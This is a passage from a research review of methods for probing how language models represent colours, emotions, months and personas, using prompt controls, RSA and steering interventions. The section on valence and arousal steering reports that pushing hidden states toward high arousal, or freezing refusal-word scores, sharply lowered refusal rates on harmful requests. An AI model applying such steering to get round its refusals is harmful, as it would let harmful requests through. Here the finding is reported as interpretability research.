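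The exact share of models with a strong default colour is uncertain. One passage in the paper puts the share at 17%, with another 25% in a separate group that had a default only for certain kinds of input. The stated rule also requires a model to favour the same colour for at least three of the four kinds of input, but the full list includes some models that did so for only two.

A model's default answer matters when it happens to match the right one. The models most often chose the greyish-blue cell for "winter", and people also chose a blue. If a model also picks that cell for "Glimborp", its answer for "winter" is no evidence that it associates winter with blue.

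These models learned from pictures and captions, so text-only models may have different defaults, but the same control would work for them. Where a model's probabilities are available, a researcher could score each answer $a$ by how much the stimulus changes its probability:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log P(a \mid \text{stimulus}) - \log P(a \mid \text{nonsense})$$

Both probabilities come from the same template. If a model answers "blue" with 30% probability for both "winter" and "Glimborp", the score is zero. If the probability for "winter" is 60% instead, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

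One nonsense word isn't enough, because its sound alone may carry associations. Blumer and colleagues found that models tend to favour soft-sounding names. Leaving the stimulus out isn't a good substitute when reading hidden states, because the colour template would then end on "as", which isn't comparable with the last token of a colour code.

For hex codes, nonsense stimuli could also test the effect of spelling. One could replace each of the sixteen digits with a different letter from G to V, so that #9B081A became #PRGOHQ. Any two codes would still differ in the same number of characters, but they would no longer stand for colours. If the altered codes still formed a colour ring, spelling alone could produce one. The test isn't perfect, because a tokeniser would split the new codes differently.

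### Comparing several templates

Nothing in this evidence gives a general figure for how much a paraphrase changes a concept map. A study can measure it for its own stimuli with little extra work:

1. Write at least five templates that ask for the same aspect of the stimulus, before looking at any results. End them all on the same words, so that a change of token position doesn't look like an effect of wording.
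2. Run every stimulus through every template. Let the model continue some of the prompts, to check that it is doing the intended task.
3. For each template and layer, subtract the average hidden state and calculate a dissimilarity matrix.
4. Correlate the matrices from every pair of templates. This is ordinary RSA with another template in place of the human baseline. Five templates give ten correlations per layer.
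5. Correlate each matrix with the human baseline and report every score, with the mean and the spread.
6. Repeat the analysis with nonsense stimuli.

Testing fourteen colours with five templates takes 70 runs per model, not counting the nonsense stimuli, and most of these runs generate no text. Having several templates also lets a researcher find the best layer with one template and report the scores from the others at that layer. This reduces, but does not eliminate, the bias from picking the highest of many noisy scores, because all the templates share the same stimuli.

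The correlations between templates also indicate how many are enough. If they average $r$, and the wordings affect the matrices independently, then the average of $K$ matrices should correlate with the average from $K$ new templates at about

$$R = \frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\,r}.$$

With five templates and an $r$ of 0.5, this gives 0.83. The estimate is too high if the templates share a bias, as five paraphrases that all mention "description" might.

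High agreement between templates also doesn't rule out an effect of spelling. Every template contains the same codes, so codes with similar spellings could produce the same false pattern in each one. The researcher should remove the contribution of string distance from each matrix and recalculate the correlations.

The spread matters because very different results can have the same mean. Suppose five templates in one study score 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 for agreement with the human baseline, and five in another study score 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.19. Both sets average 0.60, but the choice of template hardly matters in the first study. In the second, four templates give similar scores and the fifth has probably changed the task, so the researcher should read its completions before interpreting the average.

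## Minimal prompts compared with richer ones

A researcher can enrich a minimal prompt, such as a bare colour code or name, with an instruction to imagine something, worked examples or a full description. The extra text may draw out knowledge that the model doesn't apply to the code or name alone. Unlike a paraphrase, it may also give the model new information about the stimulus, including the structure that the researcher then measures.

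Suppose a study adds one sentence to the prompt for #9B081A. If the sentence is "Imagine seeing this colour", the model still has to infer from the code that the colour is a dark red, whereas "This colour is a dark red" supplies that information. The instruction to imagine is also the same for every code, so it can't by itself place the reds near the oranges. A sentence that names the colour changes from code to code, so a map of those sentences alone might already form a ring.

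Worked examples are harder to classify. A researcher can use the same examples for every stimulus, but they may still reveal how some of the stimuli are related. Text that the model writes is also hard to classify, because it differs between stimuli but the researcher doesn't supply it.

### Cues to see or hear

*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* tested fixed cues on 1,024 captions of Wikipedia pictures and 975 captions of sound clips. Qwen3-32B, which learned only from text, received each caption with an instruction to imagine seeing it, an instruction to imagine hearing it, or neither. The researchers compared its hidden states with those of DINOv2, an image model that processed the pictures, and BEATs, an audio model that processed the sounds. The score for each comparison was the share of nearest neighbours that Qwen3-32B had in common with the other model.

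The study used two readouts, both averaged over all layers. One came from a single pass over the prompt, and the other was averaged over 128 tokens that the model then generated. Generating text raised the match with the image and audio models even without a cue. Adding a cue for the matching sense raised it further, but a cue lowered the match in a single pass.

Part of the single-pass drop may come from the averaging. The paper's formula includes the cue's words in the average, and their hidden states are the same in every prompt. These shared states can change which captions are closest by cosine similarity, so the drop doesn't prove that the cue disturbed the model's representation of the caption.

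The generated texts suggest why writing helps. One caption named nasi goreng Pattaya, a fried-rice dish served in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about the countries where people eat it, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it wrote about rice, omelette and toppings, and the neighbours were other dishes. Another caption described a beetle's smell and range but not its appearance. The model clearly drew on knowledge from outside the caption when it reasoned that a beetle must have an exoskeleton and is perhaps dark. Most of the new neighbours were insects.

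The cue could also mislead the model. Given the caption "MOLA map of Suess" without a cue, the model correctly explained that MOLA was an instrument for mapping Mars. With the cue, it speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the caption's neighbours were no longer about Mars.

### Whether the added words do the work

To test whether sensory language caused the improvement, the researchers had 256-token continuations rewritten to remove sensory words but keep the events. The match with both the image model and the audio model fell significantly. Rewriting a visual text to be about sound moved the match from the image model towards the audio model, and the reverse rewriting did the opposite.

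They also tested whether any visual words would help. For each caption, they drew ten visual attributes at random from a list of 45,092. Adding these to the caption lowered the match with the image model, and replacing the caption with them lowered it further. This rules out a benefit from visual vocabulary alone, but the test is easy to pass because ten unrelated words per caption shift each hidden state in a different direction, much as random tokens did in Gurnee and Tegmark's study of place names. Plausible but wrong details, such as the usual toppings of a different rice dish, would be a harder control.

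The rewriting experiments also raise the possibility that the score mainly measures how well the generated text describes the picture, since the hidden states come from processing that text. One could test this by giving the same texts to another model, or by comparing them by the number of words they share. If the same captions came out as neighbours, the knowledge would still have come from Qwen3-32B, but its hidden states would reveal little beyond what a reader could learn from its answer.

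The match improved as the model generated more text, up to 256 tokens, but could decline by 512, when the text tended to drift off topic. At 32 or 64 tokens, the model often did little more than restate the request. At 256 tokens, either cue improved the match with both the image and the audio model. Some of the benefit therefore comes from elaborating on the scene in general, since a description of a barking dog is useful for both sight and sound.

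The wording of the instruction also mattered. "Describe" could produce a better match than "imagine", and a phrase such as "they imagined seeing" produced a much worse match than a direct instruction. Apparently the word "seeing" isn't enough, and the model has to carry out the instruction.

In most of the model sizes tested, texts written without a sensory cue were more similar to those written with the cue to see than to those written with the cue to hear, even when the captions described sounds. With a minimal prompt, the model's defaults may therefore determine which sense the text reflects.

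A separate experiment tested whether cues improve answers. An image model wrote captions for pictures from a benchmark called MME, and Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions from the captions alone. An instruction to imagine seeing the caption raised accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14% on 2,334 questions, or 55 more correct answers. The researchers call the gain significant. Because both prompts used the same questions, the gain would be significant at the usual 5% level if fewer than about 790 answers changed between right and wrong. The instruction did not help with questions that needed calculation or translation.

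However, the cue replaced an instruction to answer "by using the CAPTION". In one example, the caption described skaters on a frozen river, and the question was whether the artwork exists as a painting. Without the cue, the model answered no because the caption didn't mention a painting. With it, the model recalled a similar work by the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp and correctly answered yes. The gain may come partly from letting the model go beyond the caption. Adding the cue while keeping the original instruction could separate the two effects.

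### Examples that teach a mapping

Worked examples have a longer history in this research. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested GPT-3 with rotated colour names. Each prompt contained 63 examples: three primary colours, three secondary colours and 57 colours from one region of the colour space, such as the reds. GPT-3 then had to name an RGB triple from outside that region.

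Such a prompt supplies a lot of structure, so the researchers needed to separate what GPT-3 learned from the examples from what it had already learned. One control, rotation, kept the relations among colours intact. In another, they assigned names to triples at random, which destroyed those relations.

| Names assigned | First answer correct | Correct answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| correctly | 23% | 34% |
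| after rotation | 21% | 36% |
| at random | 11% | 13% |

The paper's text gives over 40% for the first answer, which doesn't match its table. GPT-3 did much worse with random names, so its score depended on the relations among the colours. Four GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters got at most 11% of first answers right with the real colours, so the same examples evidently don't help every model.

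The scoring may account for part of this. An answer counted as correct if it was part of the right name, so "blue" was correct for "navy blue". Blue was also among the examples in every prompt. A model could therefore score points by naming the nearest example, which would work equally well after rotation but not with random names. When Patel and Pavlick required exact matches in another analysis, the scores were lower but followed the same pattern, so copying can't explain the whole result.

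### More examples and a more stable structure

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, prompted the model with examples about concepts other than the one being tested. Each example gave a description, an arrow and the word described. The prompt ended with a new description and an arrow, and the model had to supply the word. For example, it should answer "Earth's natural satellite" with "moon". The stimuli came from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects with definitions.

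LLaMA3-70B gave the right word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. Further examples made little difference. The researchers also used the second-to-last layer's hidden state at the final arrow to compare the relations among concepts under different sets of examples. In a representational similarity analysis (RSA), the correlation with the relations found using 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24.

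The description of each object stayed the same while the number of examples grew, so the examples can't have supplied facts about the object. They probably helped by clarifying the task, including what kind of word to give. But the model is about to write that word when it reaches the arrow, so the relations may become more stable there simply because the model becomes more certain of its answer. The study also didn't test a prompt without examples, which would be the closest to a minimal prompt.

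Stable relations could still differ from human ones. Xu and colleagues tested this with more than 450,000 judgements in which people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. For the model, the two objects with the most similar hidden states formed a pair, and the third was the odd one out. Because people disagree, even an ideal prediction could match only 67.7% of the choices, a limit called the noise ceiling.

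| Source of the similarities | Choices matched | Progress from guessing to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| FastText word vectors | 43.5% | 30% |
| DeConf word-sense vectors | 49.7% | 48% |
| LLaMA3-70B with 48 examples | 52.4% | 56% |

Accuracy improved with more examples but levelled off after 48. The model failed most often when people had relied on colour. The seven deciding properties with the highest failure rates were yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-coloured and white. Texture and shape came next.

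Xu and colleagues suggest that colour information may be hard to learn from text, or missing from it. The prompt could also explain the result, since a definition of a lemon may not mention that it is yellow, and the model may not need its colour to produce the word "lemon". GPT-4 matched people well when Mukherjee and colleagues asked it directly about the colours of fruit. Adding a fixed question about colour to Xu and colleagues' prompts would show whether LLaMA3-70B lacks the information or just doesn't represent it strongly while naming objects.

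Their own results on other features show how a few examples can change which relations a model represents. To rate animals by size, they gave one example at each extreme, such as a whale and an ant, and measured where the other animals lay along the line between them. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The examples supplied the ends of the scale, but the model still outperformed older word vectors when the researchers left out the extreme items.

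The descriptions may have supplied more of the structure than the examples. Hidden states from prompts with 24 examples placed 90.6% of objects in the right category, compared with 77.9% for FastText. But a dictionary definition usually names a broader category, while the FastText vectors were based only on the object's name. When the researchers shuffled all the words of a description, LLaMA3-70B still produced the right name 77.5% of the time, so the individual words carry much of the information. A fairer baseline would average the FastText vectors of the words in each definition.

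Examples can also reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues paired the description being tested with a wrong label, such as a random letter, and added correct examples of other concepts. LLaMA3-70B copied the wrong label when it was the only example, but gave the right word more often as the number of correct examples grew. LLaMA3-8B never recovered its normal accuracy, and did particularly badly with meaningless labels. Singh and Chopra's models are similar in size to the 8B model, so adding examples to their prompts would carry more risk than the 70B results suggest.

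### Short and detailed profiles of people

The problem of supplied structure is clearest with descriptions of people, because each person has a different text. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared detailed profiles of five invented people with short versions that gave little more than age, gender and occupation. DeepSeek's chat model took a 120-item personality questionnaire 300 times with each profile. Each test scored five traits, including extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions).

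Bai and colleagues conclude that detail makes a simulated personality more stable, but their main measure may not show this. They calculated how far each test lay from the average, using Mahalanobis distance, which rescales scores by how much they vary. If they did this separately for each set of $n$ tests on $p$ traits, as is usual, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i^2 = \frac{p(n-1)}{n}$$

where $D_i$ is the distance for test $i$. With 300 tests and five traits, the average is 4.98 however much the scores vary. The detailed profiles did have less relative variation in these distances in all five cases. That reflects the shape of the distribution of scores, which can change without any change in their overall spread.

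Their test of whether an algorithm could tell the profiles apart is more informative. The algorithm grouped the questionnaire results without knowing which profile had produced them, and the researchers scored the groups on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For all five people together, the score rose from 0.73 with short profiles to 0.98 with detailed ones. Detail helped mainly when two people were hard to distinguish without it. Nearly all the improvement came from one pair, whose score rose from 0.08 to 0.92, while the other four pairs tested already scored at least 0.95 with short profiles.

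Two profiles can be distinguishable without either being realistic. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues compared groups of 600 simulated people with human survey data on how personality traits change with age. The table gives the distance from the human data, where lower is better.

| Source of the profiles | Neuroticism | Extraversion | All five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| census data, expanded by the model | 32.2 | 21.1 | 70.3 |
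| the same, with an instruction to answer honestly | 26.5 | 24.4 | 63.5 |
| long stories that the model wrote as a novelist | 10.0 | 30.8 | 51.2 |
| fictional characters from Wikidata | 4.9 | 13.8 | 23.8 |

The expanded profiles produced people who were too agreeable, too conscientious and not neurotic enough. The researchers blame training that favours positive language. An instruction not to appear perfect reduced the bias only a little, but asking for realistic stories reduced it more. This suggests that much of the bias was in the profiles. But the stories made extraversion less realistic, so more detail didn't improve every trait.

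Bai and colleagues propose a "scaling law" by which more detailed and realistic profiles bring a simulated population closer to a real one. The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the profiles in the last row describe characters that human authors created and aren't necessarily longer than the model's stories. Fictional characters also aren't a sample of the public. The experiment had no group with bare demographic profiles, so it can't show whether the model's added detail increased the bias or failed to remove it.

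### Interviews with invented people

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, generated life stories as interviews. They used base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants, because such training tends to make a model's voices more alike. The models answered open-ended questions from an oral-history project, and another model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The researchers produced around 40,000 stories, averaging about 2,500 tokens each, and matched them to survey participants by characteristics such as age, education and party.

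They then asked survey questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other. In one survey, people rated the two parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The table shows the gap between the two sides' ratings of Democrats and the effect size, which is that gap divided by how much individual answers vary. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to move to match the human distribution.

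| Respondents | Gap | Effect size | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 1.63 | 2.21 | – |
| Mistral-Small, list of demographic answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-Small, story from a single question | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.103 |
| Mistral-Small, interview | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o, with notes by simulated experts | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.155 |

Most of the improvement came from using any life story instead of a list of demographic facts, and the interview added less. In 25 of 30 comparisons across three surveys and five base models, interviews gave the smallest distance of any prompt used with the same model. All five exceptions were for Republicans.

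The GPT-4o result shows how enrichment can distort a simulation. Its prompts included notes about each person that the model had written in the role of experts such as psychologists. The gap was closer to the human gap than in any of the Mistral-Small results, but the effect size was far too large. Dividing the gap by the effect size shows that GPT-4o's answers varied less than half as much as people's. The expert notes may have led the model to answer as a typical member of each person's party. GPT-4o has also had assistant training, which the base models lack, so the notes may not be the only cause.

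Kang and colleagues also found that longer stories, averaging 2,107 words instead of 598, gave a closer match to people. Rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Extra text is therefore less useful if it contradicts itself.

A model invented these stories, so they contain no new facts about the survey participants. They may help by giving the answering model a coherent person to speak as. But if a story's narrator expresses distrust of the other party, the survey answer may only repeat that opinion. Repeating the survey with every political statement removed from the stories would show how much of the match depends on such opinions.

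### Matching the prompt to the question

The best prompt depends on what the researcher wants to know. A minimal prompt suits studies of what a model represents by default when it processes a stimulus. A poor result with such a prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model may not have recognised the task.

A fixed cue or set of examples helps show what the model can represent once the task is clear. The examples should come from outside the test set and should not reveal the relations under study, unless a control such as Patel and Pavlick's rotation accounts for what they teach. Letting the model write at length tests what it can work out with the help of any reasoning it writes. In that case, researchers should attribute the result to the model and its generated text together.

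A full description written by someone else is useful for simulating a person or identifying an object, but it mainly tests how well the model uses the information in the prompt. It is weak evidence about what the model knew beforehand. The strong effect of basic colour terms in Loyola and colleagues' study illustrates this, since "dark red" already names the category that the model would have to infer from a hex code.

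### A direct comparison

The studies above differ in their stimuli, models and readouts, so none of them measures the cost or benefit of a minimal prompt directly. A controlled comparison could use the same hex codes in the same open-weight models under six conditions:

| Prompt | Text added to the colour code |
|---|---|
| minimal | none |
| cue | the same instruction to imagine seeing the colour |
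| examples | the same few codes and names, none of them in the test set |
| generated description | up to 128 tokens that the model writes about the code |
| correct description | a short phrase such as "dark red" |
| mismatched description | the correct phrase for a different colour |

Every prompt should end with the same fixed words, as in a comparison of templates. When the model generates the description, the experimenter should stop it and then add those words. Another control could replace the cue with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

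The researcher would also test the generated and correct descriptions without the hex codes, removing any copies of the code from the text. If descriptions such as "dark red" match human judgements as well alone as they do with the codes, the codes add nothing measurable. For generated descriptions, this result would also mean the model had decoded the colour and put the relevant information into words.

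When the complete prompt does better than the text alone, a partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after allowing for the text:

$$r_{\text{rest}} = \frac{r_{PH} - r_{PT}\,r_{TH}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PT}^2)(1-r_{TH}^2)}}$$

Here $P$ is the dissimilarity matrix from the complete prompts, $T$ is the matrix from the added text alone, and $H$ is the human baseline. Each $r$ is the correlation between two of these matrices. Suppose $P$ correlates at 0.7 with $H$ and at 0.8 with $T$. If $T$ correlates at 0.6 with $H$, the correlation between $P$ and $H$ that remains after controlling for $T$ is 0.46. If $T$ correlates at 0.8 with $H$, only 0.17 remains. Noise in $T$ would inflate the remaining correlation, so the researcher should average $T$ over several templates.

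The mismatched descriptions test whether the hex code or the description has more influence on the hidden state when the two conflict. If the prompt gives the code for a dark red but calls it light blue, the hidden state may end up near the blues. That would show that the description can override the code, so a good color map produced with correct descriptions is poor evidence that the model can decode hex codes. If the state stays near the reds, the code had more influence.

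Fourteen colours are probably too few to detect modest differences between these conditions. A larger study could use 100 codes and compare them with CIELAB distances, which need no new human ratings. With six kinds of prompt and two sets of descriptions without codes, this would take 800 prompts per model for each template.

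## Whether the structure found is knowledge the model uses

Word statistics alone might produce a human-like colour map, even one that passes every check for wording and spelling, because words for similar things appear in similar contexts. Such a map would be a by-product of the training text rather than knowledge about colour, and it need not affect anything the model does.

Word statistics explain much of the structure, at least for words, but the structure could still be knowledge. Whether a model uses it is a separate question, and each part of this argument needs its own evidence.

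### Circles from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out in detail how word statistics could produce rings. They start from word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from how often words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ in the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, the learned lists $w_i$ and $w_j$ roughly satisfy

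$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

The right-hand side is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict. For months, it depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the table of values is then the row above shifted by one place, and the main directions of variation in such a table are waves around the year. The slowest wave is a cosine and sine pair, which places month $i$ at

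$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\right).$$

These points form a circle with the months in order. For example, suppose each of the four seasons has a value of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with the opposite season. After subtracting the average, the slow pair accounts for 89% of the variation, so a two-dimensional map loses only 11%.

A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve, much like the arc Singh and Chopra found for tones. The predicted shapes matched those in both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of large language models.

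The circle doesn't require months to appear together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry pairing two months from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 Wikipedia words, and the embeddings still put the months in the right order. They left out May, which is also a common verb. Other words supply the seasonal information, since "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words were not.

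### Does this explain the ring away?

The account explains how a text-only model could acquire a ring, but it doesn't show that the ring represents no knowledge. "Ski" appears near "December" because people ski in winter, so a model that learns this pattern has learned something true about the year. A text-only model can learn such facts only if its training text carries them in some form.

However, the account weakens the ring as evidence of anything further. A fixed table of word vectors has the same circle, and it doesn't reason about months. If the training text produces this geometry whether or not any later computation uses it, finding the geometry is no evidence that the model uses it.

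Karkada and colleagues list the colour wheel among the concepts their account should cover, but they tested only time and place. Colour names probably fit the symmetry less neatly than months do, because "red" and "green" often appear together in texts about traffic lights and Christmas even though they are far apart on the wheel. Words such as "blood" and "grass" might compensate, as seasonal words do for months.

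The account extends to hex codes only indirectly. It places each word using that word's own counts, and most hex codes are too rare to have useful counts. Counts for a token such as "081" don't help either, because the token occurs in codes for very different colours.

More plausibly, word statistics give colour *names* a ring, and the model separately learns to decode a hex code into the region of the matching name. Counts of word pairs don't explain this decoding, which is a computation on digits. A separate decoding step would also explain why colour names match human perception in earlier layers than codes do.

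### Changing a hidden state

To find out whether a model uses the information that a classifier can recover from a hidden state, a researcher has to change the state and watch the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models settle on which language to write in, uses two such changes. For a hidden state $h$, a direction $d$ of length 1 and an average state $\mu$, they are essentially

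$$h' = h + \alpha\, d \quad\text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d \quad\text{(ablation)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Steering tests whether the direction can change the output, and ablation tests whether the model needs it. Both need a comparison with random directions, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt the output.

Information can be recoverable from a model even if the model doesn't use it. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied vectors that steer models in tasks learned from examples in a prompt. Editing the part that encoded a verb's preference for certain sentence structures changed the structures the model then produced. The same vectors also encoded an error signal that could have driven learning from the examples, but the model didn't use it in producing text.

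### A circle that the arithmetic bypasses

Months are an even clearer case. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. The model represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving halfway round it.

They showed this by copying part of the hidden state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases the model then answered with the sum from the months question, such as 14, or with that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. When they instead copied part of the state for 6 + 8 into a months question, the model answered "February". The circle was present throughout at the month's own token, but at the final token it appeared only from about layer 22, after the model had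 done the addition at layer 18.

The circle still has some influence. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the same model similar questions but intervened at layer 28. When they moved the state along a curve fitted through the weekdays, the most likely answer passed through the days in order, but when they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent. They conclude that the geometry shapes behaviour. The two findings are compatible, since by layer 28 the model has probably converted its sum back into a day, so the intervention changes a nearly finished answer.

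Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps around the ring changed the output little near each day and a lot between days, as if the model had seven separate states. The positions between days did not represent times of day either. Moving the state partway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while an equally large change in a direction off the ring shifted it by one to two hours.

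A colour ring might likewise consist of a few separate states, one per colour name. Hex codes are well suited to testing this because a researcher can write a prompt for any shade between red and orange, whereas there is no day between Monday and Tuesday.

Colour rings could fade in late layers because the model has already used them, so fading is not evidence that the model ignores them. Feucht and colleagues could almost perfectly control which month the model used in an addition by editing the final token's state just before that step. When they edited it immediately afterwards, their success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, apparently because the model had already used the information.

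### Steering along valence and arousal

There is direct evidence that directions resembling the human dimensions of emotion can change what a model writes. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's hidden states for Reddit comments expressing each of 27 emotions and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They had the model rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, then looked for the two directions that best predicted those ratings.

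They first checked the directions against human ratings of 44,728 single words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. A word by itself evidently conveys more about pleasantness than about agitation. If Singh and Chopra's emotion map does reflect arousal, their request to describe a person may have helped bring it out.

Sun and colleagues then added the directions to every token's state at every layer while the model responded to 130 emotionally neutral prompts. Another model scored the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the largest changes they report.

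| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| high arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| low arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

Valence steering clearly worked in both directions, but steering towards pleasantness also raised arousal about as much as steering towards arousal did. Sun and colleagues point out that people also rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant text as more arousing.

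Arousal steering affected refusals too. On a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 82.5% with a weak push towards high arousal and to 59.5% with a moderate one. Random directions changed the rate by at most about 3 percentage points. Stronger pushes had larger effects that are harder to interpret. At the greatest strength, 29% to 71% of outputs under arousal steering were abnormal text.

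Sun and colleagues explain the drop in refusals by noting that words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie towards low valence and low arousal, so steering the model in the opposite direction makes them less likely. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent the exchange as more exciting. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 words typical of refusing or complying, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26% without any steering. Freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

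The arousal direction can change behaviour partly by making certain words more or less likely. That is not enough for representation on Harding's account, which requires the model to use the information about arousal for its task. Steering a colour state towards blue could raise the same doubt if it only made the word "blue" more likely.

### Concept vectors for some relations but not others

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for relations such as "antonym" in two Llama 3.1 models. Their prompts gave worked examples in English, in another language or as multiple-choice questions. They used RSA to find the three attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) whose outputs best grouped the prompts by relation, whatever the format. They then added up these heads' average outputs to get a "concept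 vector" for each relation.

To test the effect of an antonym vector, researchers wrote prompts whose examples mixed English antonyms with French translations, so that either kind of answer would fit. Adding the vector made an antonym more likely. A vector from French antonyms worked about as well as one from English antonyms, but one from multiple-choice questions had almost no effect.

With no examples in the prompt, the condition closest to a minimal prompt, the vector produced the right answer only 14% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in the 70-billion one. Vectors built from heads chosen for their effect on the output scored 50% and 58%. Many heads with high RSA scores had little effect on the output. This is a warning for concept maps, which are also usually scored with RSA, because a component can match the expected pattern well and still contribute little to the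 answer.

No head represented "previous" or "next" consistently across formats. The highest RSA score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for verbal relations. Yet the larger model correctly identified the item before or after another in a familiar list 98% of the time. A model can therefore do a task without the representation researchers expected to find.

Opiełka and colleagues link the missing vectors to poor generalisation. On letter puzzles that required the concept "next", the larger model's accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero with a heavily shuffled one. They acknowledge that their method detects only linear representations. If Llama finds the next month by adding one to a number, as Feucht and colleagues' results suggest, it may not need a separate vector for "next".

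### What a colour intervention would look like

There appears to be no published experiment that changes a model's hidden states for hex codes and checks which colour the model then names. Loyola and colleagues' warm–cool classifiers are accurate, but they only read the states, so they don't show whether the model uses the information.

In the closest experiment, *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added a "red" direction from the text model Gemma-2-9B to the image tokens of a related model that was shown a yellow-orange square (#FFB400). As the added direction was strengthened, the most probable colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. This matches the order on the colour wheel, but a direction that only makes reddish words more probable might produce the same sequence.

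*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, using pictures of colour words printed in coloured ink. The researchers subtracted the average representation of one ink colour and added that of another. The edited representation was closer to the new colour's description than to the old one's in only 36.67% of cases.

A test with hex codes could move a red towards blue in four steps:

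1. Run many red and many blue codes through a template that ends on the same words, such as "The colour #9B081A is best described as". At the layer with the clearest ring, subtract the average red state from the average blue one. Call the difference $v$.
2. Take a red code that played no part in the averages. Add $\alpha v$ to the states of the code's tokens and every token after them, and let the model name the colour. Changing only the last token isn't enough, because later layers could still read the original digits through attention.
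3. Increase $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps and record the probability of each colour name.
4. Repeat with random directions as long as $v$, and with the difference between two groups of reds that have different digits.

If the colour information at that layer determines the name, "blue" should become more likely than "red" with $v$ but not with the control directions. To rule out that $v$ simply boosts the word "blue", the researcher could also ask the model whether the colour is closer to that of blood or of the sea.

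A further test would be to move the state around the ring in steps and check whether the model names orange, yellow, green and blue in turn. Success would suggest that the model uses the arrangement of the colours, not just the difference between two of them. The result would still apply only to the tasks tested, since a model might use its colour ring to name colours but not to mix them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the researcher might have chosen the wrong layer or direction.

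### How far the likeness extends

Even a map that the model uses would cover only part of what people know about colours and tastes. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that studied object definitions) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered seven general features, such as valence, arousal and size, as well as six senses and five kinds of bodily action. One question, for example, was how much people experience a flower by smelling it.

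For each model and feature, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the cases where they found no evidence that it did.

| Features | Text-only models (GPT-3.5, PaLM) | Models also trained on images (GPT-4, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| general | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| sensory | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| motor | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

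*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the study, concludes that language alone gives impoverished representations of concepts closely tied to the body. The difference between the columns is weaker evidence that images help, because all six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4, and Gemini, which had also learned from images, had none. These models are now several generations old, so the exact counts may not hold for current ones.

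The pattern partly fits the results from minimal prompts. Valence and arousal are among the general features, and emotion maps stayed stable into late layers. Taste produced the weakest maps, and it had the largest shortfall of any feature for every model except GPT-4.

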